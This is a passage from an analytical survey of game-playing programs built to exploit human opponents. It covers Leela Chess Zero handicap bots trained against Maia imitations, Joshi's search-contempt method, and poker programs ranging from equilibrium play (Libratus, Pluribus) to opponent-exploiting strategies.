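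Hamade and colleagues did not test human players either. A program playing a stranger would first have to estimate their skill, which doesn't take many games. The method in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) identified Go players' skill levels with 80% accuracy from 10 games and 92% from 20. Models of individual players are also becoming easier to build. Versions of Maia tuned to one player have predicted up to 65% of that player's moves, but Carlson notes that this tuning needs at least 5,000 of the player's games. According to Maia Chess, a newer method can imitate a player's style from 20 games.

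## Leela's handicap bots, trained against imitations of human players

Antimaia's traps could not improve on plain Stockfish's perfect score against Maia. Handicap games leave more room for improvement. Volunteers have built bots from Leela Chess Zero that start without a knight, a rook, two knights or even the queen, and anyone can play them on Lichess. These starting positions are lost against good enough play, so the bots can score only if the opponent makes a mistake. A poster called towforce made this argument in *Queen for Knight challenge*, a discussion with the grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2026). Weak programs make mistakes too, so the bots have a human-targeted capability only if they gain more from people's mistakes than from those of equally strong programs.

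### Learning both sides of an unequal game

Kaufman tunes and tests the bots and runs them on home computers. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman writes that for the first year the bots were ordinary Leela with the contempt setting based on win, draw and loss probabilities. Other volunteers then began to train networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger than Leela with contempt alone.

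In the training games, a Leela network that starts a piece short, sometimes with contempt switched on, plays a program that imitates people. For the imitator, the group first used existing networks such as Maia 1900 and Maia 2200, and later made some of its own. After 100,000 to 500,000 games, the group trains an existing strong network on the records. Kaufman thinks that training a network from scratch would take millions of games, though it might eventually produce even stronger networks.

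The programs never switch colours. Kolby McGowan, who has generated many of the games, explained why in the same discussion. A strong engine always plays White at a disadvantage, and an imitation of a person always plays Black, so the network learns to play at odds as White and like a human as Black. When it looks ahead, it can then find moves that people are likely to answer wrongly, without consulting Maia during the game.

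The training also changes how the network evaluates positions. *LeelaQueenOdds*, by the developer notune, describes the queen-odds network as "trained specifically to win against humans" and warns that it is unlikely to work for normal chess. The network rates the starting position without its queen as completely equal. That is badly wrong as a judgement about chess, but it may be a reasonable forecast of the result against opponents like those in its training games.

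To help the group decide which versions to use, Kaufman also tests new networks and search changes, mainly against human-like networks of suitable strength. In December 2025, a new queen-odds network gained about 50 Elo points against bots, and early results against people seemed to confirm a similar or larger gain. An improvement that worked only against conventional engines would probably fail these tests.

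The network always had White in training, so when it plays Black, the software has to swap the colours before the network can evaluate the game. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cited a survey of blitz games against the queen-odds bot. People needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even when the bot had White, but only 2607 when it had Black. Kaufman attributed the difference to the training, but Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* estimates that having White is worth about 100 Elo points in odds chess anyway. That would leave only about 60 of the 160 points to be explained by the network's lack of training as Black.

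### Freezing the opponent's replies

A prediction of human replies is of little use if the search soon replaces them with the best ones, which is what Leela's ordinary search does. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. At each position *s*, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + U(s,a)

where

U(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

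Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the probability the network gave the move, N is how many times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. U is large for moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so Q gradually matters more.

The same rule applies at the opponent's turns, with Q measured from the opponent's side. The search starts with the replies to which the network assigns high probability, then concentrates on the strongest one it can find. A trap's evaluation therefore starts high and falls as the search finds the opponent's best answer, even if most people would fall into the trap.

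Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed the rule at the opponent's turns only. The search works normally until it has visited a position a set number of times, called N_scl. It then records how many of those visits went to each reply, N_scl(s,a), and chooses all later replies at random in the same proportions:

probability of reply a = N_scl(s,a) / N_scl

From then on, the proportions stay the same, however badly a reply turns out for the opponent. On the bot's own turns, the search still looks for the strongest move. If N_scl is infinite, the method is the same as ordinary search.

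Take move X from the earlier example, which gains 5 if the opponent misses the right reply and 0 if they find it. The alternative, Y, always gains 1. Suppose that the first 40 visits include 30 to the wrong reply and 10 to the right one. With invented figures for how ordinary search might continue, the value of X would change like this:

| Visits after move X | Ordinary search: share going to the right reply | Ordinary search: value of X | Replies frozen at 40 visits: value of X |
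|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 400 | 90% | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| 4,000 | 99% | 0.05 | 3.75 |

Ordinary search would rank X first after 40 visits and Y first after 400. With frozen replies, X stays first, and the search uses the additional visits to find the best way to punish the mistake.

Joshi published the code under the name amjshl, in *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*. In the accompanying notes, Joshi suggests interpreting the limit as the number of positions the opponent examines, so a stronger opponent calls for a higher limit. For the queen-odds bot playing White, notune recommends settings that let the bot examine 15,000 positions per move but set the opponent's limit at 40.

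The frozen replies therefore combine the network's prediction of what people are likely to play with an assumption, built in through the low limit, that the opponent calculates very little. Only the prediction is specifically about people.

Joshi also tried search-contempt in ordinary chess, with Leela playing itself and a limit of 5. In one position, the best move was a rook move that kept the game level. The search chose a pawn advance instead, because the network rated the resulting position as about even. White was actually losing, at −0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1, but five visits for the opponent were too few to reveal this. Search-contempt can therefore exploit Leela's own errors, which have nothing to do with people. The handicap bots differ because their training involves human play.

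### More search, worse results

Before search-contempt, the bots got better with more search only up to a point, after which they got worse. Their developers therefore limited them to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Joshi measured the effect at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with search-contempt |
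|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Searching 25 times as many positions, which normally makes an engine considerably stronger, reduced the win rate of ordinary search by about ten percentage points and raised that of search-contempt by 24. According to Joshi, with more search the bot using ordinary search began to play like the strongest engines in normal chess, which are worse at giving odds. Search-contempt freezes the simulated opponent's replies, so the opponent stays fallible while the bot searches more deeply for its own moves.

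Joshi doesn't identify the fixed opponent or give the number of games. The opponent may have been an imitation of a human player, since notune tested the queen-odds network against a version of Maia 2200, but this is only a guess. The gap at 20,000 positions is very large, but the difference between 23.4% and 25.4% could easily be chance if there were only a few hundred games.

Joshi also reports that the bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online after adopting search-contempt, and notune puts the gain at 200 for the queen-odds bot. In the experiment, the difference between the two methods' best results corresponds to about 365 Elo points, if the win percentages count draws as half. The method may therefore help less against people than it did against the fixed opponent. But the online figures come from a changing population of players, and the bots may not have used the experiment's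 settings.

The developers have since changed the search again. McGowan said in December 2025 that it now spends some of its visits on ordinary search at the opponent's turns, to prevent most of the blunders caused by a low limit. The rest go to the frozen replies, whose share grows as the search continues. But "the search eventually refutes itself and stops trying for tricks". One possible fix is to give the simulated person a separate small search at each turn, so that it can't use what the bot has found by looking further ahead.

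### Results against people

Leela's first specialised network, built for knight odds, played an unofficial online match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in 2024, with 15 minutes per side plus 10 seconds per move. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result against grandmasters at this handicap and speed was by Komodo Dragon, a conventional top engine, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches.

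In May 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, played 16 blitz games against the knight-odds bot. He won the first, drew two and lost thirteen. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, noted that this 12.5% score was much better than that of other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins.

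Nakamura did better at rook odds but still lost the match 9½ to 4½, despite having White in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman wrote in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. Kaufman estimates that a rook is worth only about four at the start of the game, on a scale where removing one particular pawn counts as one. Chess books usually value a rook at five pawns and a knight at three.

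Most of these games were fast. The main exception was an event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, where 19 players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move against the bots. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes prizes for wins and draws and conditions that ruled out cheating. The bots played at blitz speed, and one home computer handled up to 12 games at once.

In the 31 games at rook odds, the bot won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166 from FIDE, the international chess federation. This gives the bot a performance rating of 2321, the rating that would predict its score against those opponents. The figure may be too low, since 12 of the 17 players who received rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings indicate.

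| Handicap | Opponents | Time per player | Bot's wins, draws and losses | Bot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s per move | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s per move | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s per move | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s per move | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 min + 30 s per move | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

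By 6 December 2025, the bots had played more than a million games on Lichess, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, at three minutes each, against international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize, with a total score of 20 to 14. The runner-up, international master Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32.

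A second challenge began on 21 March, with the bot starting each game without its two knights. It offered the same prize to the first eligible player with a winning overall score that included at least ten wins.

### Avoiding exchanges and finding unfamiliar ground

The bots usually avoid exchanging pieces of equal value, even when this makes their position worse. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives the example of a knight retreat that an equally strong opponent would probably punish. It also shows several strange pawn structures and argues that Leela seeks them out because people have little experience with them.

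A side with less material has a reason to avoid exchanges against any opponent. If one side has 9 points of material and the other 8, exchanging 4 points from each leaves a ratio of 5 to 4, which is worse for the side with less. For this reason, Kaufman rejected another forum member's suggestion that the bots' style probably works less well against engines. A program that avoids exchanges when giving odds plays better odds chess, and it would avoid them even without any knowledge of people.

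The unusual pawn structures are more likely to be aimed at people. A conventional engine calculates in unfamiliar positions much as it does in familiar ones, while people rely on patterns they have seen before. A network that learned from human games might also struggle in unfamiliar positions, so training against it could reward this style. But the Lichess article gives selected examples rather than statistics, and the missing pieces could make normal pawn structures unsuitable for reasons unrelated to human weaknesses.

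In the games with a queen against a knight, Leela often aimed for closed positions where the opponent couldn't make progress without giving back material. The anti-human settings of the 1990s avoided such positions. But a closed position makes a large material advantage harder to use, so avoiding one could be a mistake for a bot that starts far behind.

### Strength and time pressure

A simpler explanation for these results is that Leela is far stronger than any person, and that people blunder when they are short of time. Strength clearly matters, because once a human playing with rook odds loses a piece, the remaining handicap is small and the opponent is still a superhuman engine. The developers have changed the search to examine more positions when the bot's position is no longer objectively lost.

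Some of the specialised networks' improvement also came from handling unusual positions better. Leela's regular networks seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board, and so neglected weaknesses in their pawns. Correcting that error would help against any opponent.

But strength alone doesn't explain why ordinary search did worse at queen odds when it examined more positions, or why the bot did better after a change that makes it underestimate its opponent. Komodo Dragon's record also suggests that a superhuman engine can do poorly at odds. It scored 33% against grandmasters at knight odds, while the specialised Leela scored 83% against Lenderman at the same speed. The difference is too large to be luck, although Leela played a different grandmaster in an unofficial match.

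The effect of time pressure is harder to separate from the bots' skill because the bots always play quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* argued that anyone able to beat Leela at knight odds in long games would be evenly matched with it at some faster speed. In the 2026 discussion, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz results prove little because people easily make blind errors without time to think. Kaufman agreed that a bot's performance rating would be several hundred points lower in long games.

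The rook-odds bot had a performance rating of 2909 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly in games of three minutes plus two seconds per move, but 2321 in the longer games in Jerusalem. This suggests that the extra time was worth roughly 600 points to the bot's human opponents, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for the difference between blitz and long games in normal chess. The 100-point difference might mean that time matters more at odds, but with so few games, chance alone could shift the estimate by about 140 points in either direction.

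Even with plenty of time, then, a player rated about 2300 would have been roughly an even match for the bot when starting a rook ahead. The bot usually won by creating complicated positions until its opponents overlooked something, because of the complexity or because they were short of time. It rarely won because of an obvious blunder. No one won with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores as high as 90 to 92%. These scores compare a player's moves with Stockfish's, so a player could lose after a few small mistakes in an otherwise accurate game.

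Kaufman says that a human given queen odds usually has to make at least one fairly obvious blunder to lose. He also says that the end of the game can be misleading, because a simple tactical mistake may come only after the player has used most of their time resisting pressure and is already unlikely to win. Counting final blunders would then overstate how often people threw away a comfortable win.

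People also make predictable errors under time pressure, so a bot could have a human-targeted capability that depends on them. Beating the queen-for-knight bot took more than 70 moves on average. Three minutes for 70 moves is about 2.6 seconds per move, or about 3.6 with an extra second added each move. The bots' performance ratings were more than 100 points higher at the faster speeds, although many players had also gained experience before moving to the slower one. The bots trained on games between programs, so they could not learn how people behave when their clocks run low. Any advantage they gain from time pressure is probably a side effect of being hard to beat.

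### How people fight back

Xiong lost more games than he won on the first day of the challenge. He said earlier practice against the queen-odds bots had helped, and he eventually won the prize. People can therefore learn to cope with some of what the bots do, but the bots' networks don't change until their developers replace them.

The limit on the opponent's search also makes the bots vulnerable. A regular opponent, M ANSARI, noticed that the queen-odds bot occasionally made one-move blunders, sometimes straight after the opening. Kaufman thought the limit of 40 positions was the likely cause. To win without a queen, the bot has to assume fairly weak play, so it sometimes misses a strong reply that its opponent can see.

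The bots also accept draws too readily against weaker players. They evaluate positions as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so if the opening goes badly they often allow a draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger players play on and sometimes lose. In Jerusalem, the bot's performance rating was 2417 against titled players and 2321 overall.

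Players can also resist the bots by giving them nothing to attack. In the discussion of Nakamura's matches, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, whose Lichess rating was 2082, posted three drawn blitz games against the rook-odds bot. He kept the pawns locked and repeated moves while the bot rearranged its pieces without finding a way through. One game lasted 125 moves. lucasart's rules were meant to prevent this same wall of pawns. Restrepo chose which games to post, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that a player far below the bot's break-even level could avoid losing by playing only for a draw.

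### What other engines could show

Games against conventional engines would better test whether the bots target people. If an engine and a person are equally strong at normal chess, they should be about equally hard for a bot to beat at odds, unless the bot benefits from the particular mistakes that person makes. In *I wonder what is the CCRL rating of the leela odd bots*, a discussion with Uri Blass (2025), Kaufman said the bots do less well against engines without neural networks than against people of equal strength. He added that they still do better than Stockfish, Komodo or normal Leela would at the same handicap.

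If Kaufman is right, the bots have both kinds of advantage, since only part of their skill at odds carries over to games against engines. Kaufman also said that giving odds to a person rated 2500 seemed little different from giving them to a human-like bot that would be an even match for that person in normal chess. That would mean the imitations are good enough for much of what the bots learn against them to work on people.

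Blass was surprised that the bots reportedly do worse against engines than against people. Many engines don't know to exchange pieces when they are far ahead, which might make them easier opponents than people who do. The result suggests that engines avoid other mistakes that matter more. But Kaufman gave no scores, and it is hard to match a person with an engine of equal strength because their ratings usually come from different groups of opponents.

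The developers' accounts give no scores for the specialised networks against full-strength engines, either at odds or from the normal starting position. The closest evidence is in *LeelaKnightOdds* (Kaufman, 2023), written when the bot was still ordinary Leela with a very large contempt setting. Most of the bot's losses were to full-strength Stockfish at knight odds. Kaufman called that matchup ridiculous and did not expect the bot to match Stockfish even from a roughly balanced position.

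Full-strength engines may be too strong for a useful test at odds, since they could win almost every game against any opponent that started a piece behind. Kaufman suggested using Wasp, a conventional engine that likes to exchange pieces when ahead, and giving it less time or fewer positions to examine. If the weakened Wasp and a group of people scored equally well against normal Leela at knight odds, the specialised bot could play both. If the bot scored higher against the people than against Wasp, that would be direct evidence that it had learned to exploit human mistakes.

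## Poker agents: winning with and without a model of the human

Poker researchers have built programs that ignore their opponents' weaknesses and programs that look for them. Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, a talk on the University of Alberta's poker programs, called these approaches "Playing to Not Lose" and "Playing to Win". The programs that have beaten top professionals take the first approach by approximating an equilibrium strategy. In experiments against other programs rather than humans, programs that target a particular opponent have won far more from weak players.

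In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up during the hand. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand and any chips already bet), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. In heads-up no-limit, two players can bet any amount up to all their chips, while heads-up limit fixes the size of each bet. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is a bet that one player has to make before the deal. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals consider a lead of 50 mbb sizeable.

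### Learning from regret

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, the programs that beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, all use counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. The program starts by playing at random. After a simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and uses both sides' strategies to calculate how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the regret. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

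Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors throws rock and its copy throws paper. Rock scored −1, while paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1. The regret for each throw is how much more it would have scored than rock did, which is 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under a common rule, the program chooses each throw in proportion to its total regret so far, ignoring negative totals, so it would next throw paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. Its copy adjusts too, so the most likely throw keeps changing, but each throw's average frequency over all rounds approaches one third.

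In poker, the program keeps separate regrets for each situation in which it must make a decision, defined by its own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. In any two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to solve directly. Libratus and Pluribus first solved a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same, then worked out finer strategies during play. DeepStack recalculates its strategy at every decision by looking a limited distance ahead and using neural networks to estimate the value of the rest of the game. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) trained DeepStack's main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations.

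None of the three programs learned from human games. Libratus took most of its bet sizes from those common among earlier top programs, and DeepStack's random situations had pot sizes like those of older programs, but neither source describes how people play.

### The matches against professionals

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries in late 2016. Libratus played four specialists in heads-up poker over 20 days in January 2017, as Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, also by Brown and Sandholm, describes their 2019 tests of Pluribus in the six-player game, first against five professionals and then with five copies of the program against one professional.

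| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Win rate (mbb) | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | over 4 standard deviations above zero |
| Libratus | 4 specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | p = 0.028 |
| Pluribus, five copies | 1 professional at a time | 10,000 | 32 | p = 0.014 |

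The p-values give the chance that a program with no real advantage would do at least this well. The Pluribus figures are already corrected for luck, such as the strength of the cards each side received. After the same correction, DeepStack's win rate is 486 mbb, with a margin of error of 40.

DeepStack's larger lead doesn't show that it is the strongest program. Brown and Sandholm point out that its opponents did not specialise in heads-up no-limit hold'em, and only 11 completed the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack won 394 mbb from those 11 after the correction for luck, and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best of them, Martin Sturc, lost by only 70 mbb, which could have been chance.

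Libratus also beat Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 63 ± 28 mbb. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by only 12 and 24 mbb. Libratus's advantage therefore carried over to a machine opponent, as we would expect if it came from general competence.

Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack's exploitability more directly. They used a method that searches for profitable replies, given the probabilities behind a program's choices. It won more than 3,000 mbb from each of three competition programs, four times what it could win from a player who always folded, but lost at least 350 mbb to DeepStack. The method can miss weaknesses that need a longer plan to exploit, so this doesn't prove that DeepStack has none.

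People seem to find only a small part of the flaws that such a method can find. In 2015, professionals beat Claudico, an earlier program that also relied on a simplified game, by 91 mbb. Nobody reported the search method's result against Claudico, but if Claudico's flaws resembled those of the three competition programs, the professionals missed most of them. A program's results against human experts are therefore a poor guide to how exploitable it is.

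### What Libratus repaired overnight

During the match, Libratus used its human opponents' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, not to learn their weaknesses.

In the early betting rounds, Libratus followed a precomputed strategy for a limited number of bet sizes and treated any other bet as a nearby size. If the strategy covered bets of $100 and $200, for example, Libratus might answer a $150 bet as if it were $100. An opponent who noticed this could look for the sizes that Libratus answered worst. In a small version of poker, Brown and Sandholm found that a worst-case opponent could win 1,465 mbb against a program that rounded bets this way, compared with 119 mbb against one that computed a new response to the actual bet.

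Each night, Libratus chose several of the first-round bet sizes the four professionals had used, based on how often they had used each one and how far it was from the nearest size Libratus already covered. It computed a game-theoretic response to each and added the responses that were ready by morning. It did not estimate whether the professionals folded too often or bluffed too much after such bets. According to Brown and Sandholm, these responses work against all opponents, including ones Libratus has never faced.

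Brown and Sandholm say only that "to a first approximation" Libratus did not exploit its opponents, because some of its repairs assumed that the opponent would use only the newly added bet size. They describe this approach as riskier and "even exploitative", and Libratus used it only against an opponent who chose that size most of the time.

### How equilibrium play profits from mistakes

An equilibrium program gains from some of its opponent's errors but not others. Suppose the pot contains 100 chips and the program bets another 100 in the last round. At equilibrium, two thirds of these bets might be very strong hands and one third bluffs.

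An opponent with a middling hand that beats only bluffs can call or fold. Calling wins 200 chips a third of the time and loses 100 the rest of the time, for an average of 0. Folding neither wins nor loses any more chips. An opponent who always folds such hands, or always calls with them, therefore loses nothing by doing so against the equilibrium program. A program that targeted the opponent could bluff with every weak hand against someone who always folded, and never bluff against someone who always called.

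Other mistakes lose chips immediately. Calling with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff loses 100 chips every time, and folding a hand that cannot lose gives up 200. The equilibrium program wins these chips without tracking the opponent's earlier play, and it would win just as many from a machine that made the same mistakes.

### Why the guarantee fails with more than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player loses, the other wins. With three or more players, one player's mistake can help one opponent at another's expense, and two players can work together against a third, so playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player anything.

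Brown and Sandholm illustrate another problem using a game in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. If three players choose hours on a clock, 12, 4 and 8 form an equilibrium, and so do 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. But if one player takes 12 from the first set, another takes 5 from the second and the last takes 6 from the third, two of them end up next to each other, so their combined choices are not an equilibrium even though each player followed one. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

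Pluribus's developers therefore aimed for a program that consistently beat professionals in practice. Its strategy was fixed and did not adapt to opponents. When Pluribus looked ahead, it considered that each player might continue with the strategy it had learned from self-play or with one of three variants, which folded, called or raised more often. The variants stopped it from relying on one prediction, but they were not based on data about people.

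The professionals could track Pluribus's habits because every player kept the same alias throughout. Its results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days with five professionals, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that people found no weakness they could exploit. But ten thousand hands is a small sample for poker, so the professionals might have found a minor weakness without a visible effect on the results.

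### Winning more from a known opponent

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how much more a program could win at heads-up limit hold'em by exploiting its opponent than by playing an equilibrium strategy. They measured winnings in thousandths of the smaller bet size, and a player who always folds loses 750 of these units per hand.

To model an opponent, Johanson and colleagues usually recorded five million hands of it playing a simple program that called and raised at random. They counted how often the opponent took each action in each type of situation, then computed a best response to those frequencies. They also computed a compromise, which they called a restricted Nash response. This is an equilibrium strategy for the altered game that Li and Huang later used in Leduc hold'em, where *p* again sets how closely the opponent follows the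 model. For each opponent, Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that the compromise had an exploitability of about 100 in their simplified version of poker.

The most exploitable opponent was A60, a failed attempt to build an exploitative program. The last column averages the published results against the other seven programs, including the near-equilibrium program itself.

| Strategy | Winnings from A60 | Average winnings from the other seven |
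|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |

Against A60, the near-equilibrium program won only about 4% as much as the best response did, but the best response lost to every other program. The restricted response won more than six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, and it roughly broke even against the other programs.

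The best strategy depends on how likely the opponent is to be A60. Suppose the only other possibility is a prepared opponent who wins 100 from the restricted response and nothing from near-equilibrium play. Against A60, the restricted response wins 489 more than near-equilibrium play, so it is the better of the two when the chance of facing A60 is above 17%. If the prepared opponent could win 5,000 from the best response, the best response would be better than the restricted one only when that chance is above about 76%.

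A restricted response can also work against similar opponents. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239. This suggests that the restricted responses relied mainly on weaknesses the two programs shared. A restricted response to a model of many people might likewise exploit common errors and ignore individual habits, but Johanson and colleagues tested only programs.

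They also combined four counter-strategies in a program that learned during a match which one worked best. Against two competition programs that were not used in designing it, the version using restricted responses won more than a near-equilibrium strategy did, while the version using best responses did poorly. Knowing some common weaknesses was therefore useful even without a model of the particular opponent.

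### How many hands a model needs

These methods need far more data than a person would normally provide. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested restricted responses against a program similar to Orange, which had played in the First Man-Machine Poker Championship. Orange's designers made it overly aggressive by computing its strategy for a game in which the winner received 7% more than usual. Like contempt in chess, this changed the program's style by altering the value of a result, without modeling the opponent.

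With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, relying more heavily on the model made the restricted response both easier to exploit and less profitable. The model's predictions for situations that had not come up in those hands were guesses, and the response then targeted those guesses. By comparison, the four professionals who faced Libratus played a total of 120,000 hands in 20 days.

Johanson and Bowling improved the method by trusting the model only where they had data. In one version, trust started at zero for a situation they had never observed and rose to its maximum after about ten observations. This avoided the losses, but with 100 or 1,000 observed hands it gained very little over equilibrium play. Their records also showed both players' private cards in every hand, whereas a real opponent can fold without showing them. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that methods for exploiting opponents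 still needed too many hands to compete with people in anything but small games.

### Gambling only with what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm found a way to exploit opponents in repeated games without giving up the equilibrium guarantee. The program tracks its expected gain from the opponent's mistakes so far and never risks more than that amount.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this rules out exploitation altogether, because a player who chooses uniformly gains nothing on average from any throw the opponent makes. Exploitation becomes possible with the fourth throw from the start of the report, which loses to the other three. If the opponent tries it once, the equilibrium player gains 1 and can risk that 1 by throwing paper in the next round. Against the rock-lover, paper gains another 0.25 on average. If the opponent has switched to scissors, the player loses 1 and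 breaks even over the two rounds, which is all that equilibrium play guarantees.

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that safe exploitation has worked in small games, but that the usual methods need an exact equilibrium and do not scale to no-limit hold'em. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, question whether requiring a perfect safety guarantee is sensible in large games. A program's default strategy there only approximates an equilibrium and may already be exploitable, so the requirement rules out useful adaptations to preserve a guarantee the default strategy never had.

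*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a more recent program that learns to adapt to its opponents. It was trained against earlier versions of itself and against hand-written weak players, such as overly aggressive or overly cautious ones. It receives a record of all previous hands against the current opponent. In Leduc hold'em, it won about 1 big blind per hand from the weak players, compared with 0.5 for a similar program trained only by self-play, and stayed close to equilibrium play. It did about as well against weak players it had not met in training.

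When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of previous hands from the same trained program, it won only about half as much, which is good evidence that the extra winnings came from adapting to the opponent. Murgoci and colleagues describe the weak players as covering "common human-like archetypes", but they wrote those players themselves and did not test the program against people. The weak players also never changed their strategies, whereas a person who kept losing probably would.

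### Language models at the poker table

Language models can read a long record of earlier hands, so they can try to adapt to an opponent without a separate program to model that opponent. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played 900,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against one another. Their instructions were to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies.

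Each match consisted of separate 100-hand sessions. Within a session, a model saw the full record of previous hands, including the opponent's private cards even when someone had folded. The organisers replayed every sequence of cards with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. A model that adapts should do better late in a session than early on against an opponent that adapts less effectively. But this improvement might not carry over to ordinary poker, where players see much less of each other's cards.

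In PokerBattle, an earlier online event, nine language models played about 3,800 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe it as early evidence that larger models and better reasoning are associated with better poker results. The event was too small to separate close competitors reliably. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models can play at expert level without additional training or a program that computes equilibrium strategies. Murgoci and colleagues, writing the same month, cite results in which language models still struggled to match specialised poker programs, especially against equilibrium play.

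Tournament scoring can also favour exploitation. Game Arena measures average winnings over all opponents, so a model can gain as much by taking a lot from a weak opponent as by playing well against strong ones. Johanson and Bowling wrote that in two successive annual computer poker competitions, programs that lost to some opponents still won the event scored by total winnings because they took enough from the weakest ones.

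### Bots that play for money

Brown and Sandholm did not release Pluribus's code because they judged the risk too great in a game people play for money. They had interests in two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, that held exclusive licences to much of Pluribus's technology. One of the Alberta programs, PsOpti4, was sold as "Sparbot" in the software package Poker Academy. It is the best-documented commercial poker program, and it approximated an equilibrium rather than targeting people.

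A related program, PsOpti6, shows how designers might account for human limitations without exploiting human errors. It was weaker than PsOpti4, and a best response won 330 from it compared with 137 from PsOpti4. But Johanson and colleagues say its weaknesses were thought to be less obvious to people. A program with larger but less obvious flaws could therefore be the better choice against human opponents.

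Much less is public about the bots that secretly play on poker sites. *AI Poker Bots*, a guide by Patrickson from the affiliate site VIP-Grinders, covers groups of bots that work together and how sites detect and ban them. Bots at the same table could share their private cards, which would give them an advantage over any opponent, human or machine. Their winnings would then be evidence of cheating rather than of skill or of targeting human errors.

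Operators could profit from bots that adapt to weak players, and sellers have an incentive to advertise that their bots do this. There is little public evidence that the bots succeed. A seller could provide some by running the same bot against two similar groups of people, letting it use its record of players' earlier hands with only one group. Murgoci and colleagues made this kind of comparison with programs as the opponents.

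## Diplomacy agents: why a model of people was needed

Poker programs beat professionals without using any records of how people play. When researchers at Facebook, now Meta, tried the same approach on the board game Diplomacy, their agent was only about average among human players. Their later agents did much better with a model of how people play, and seem to have used it mostly to predict people and cooperate with them rather than to exploit their mistakes.

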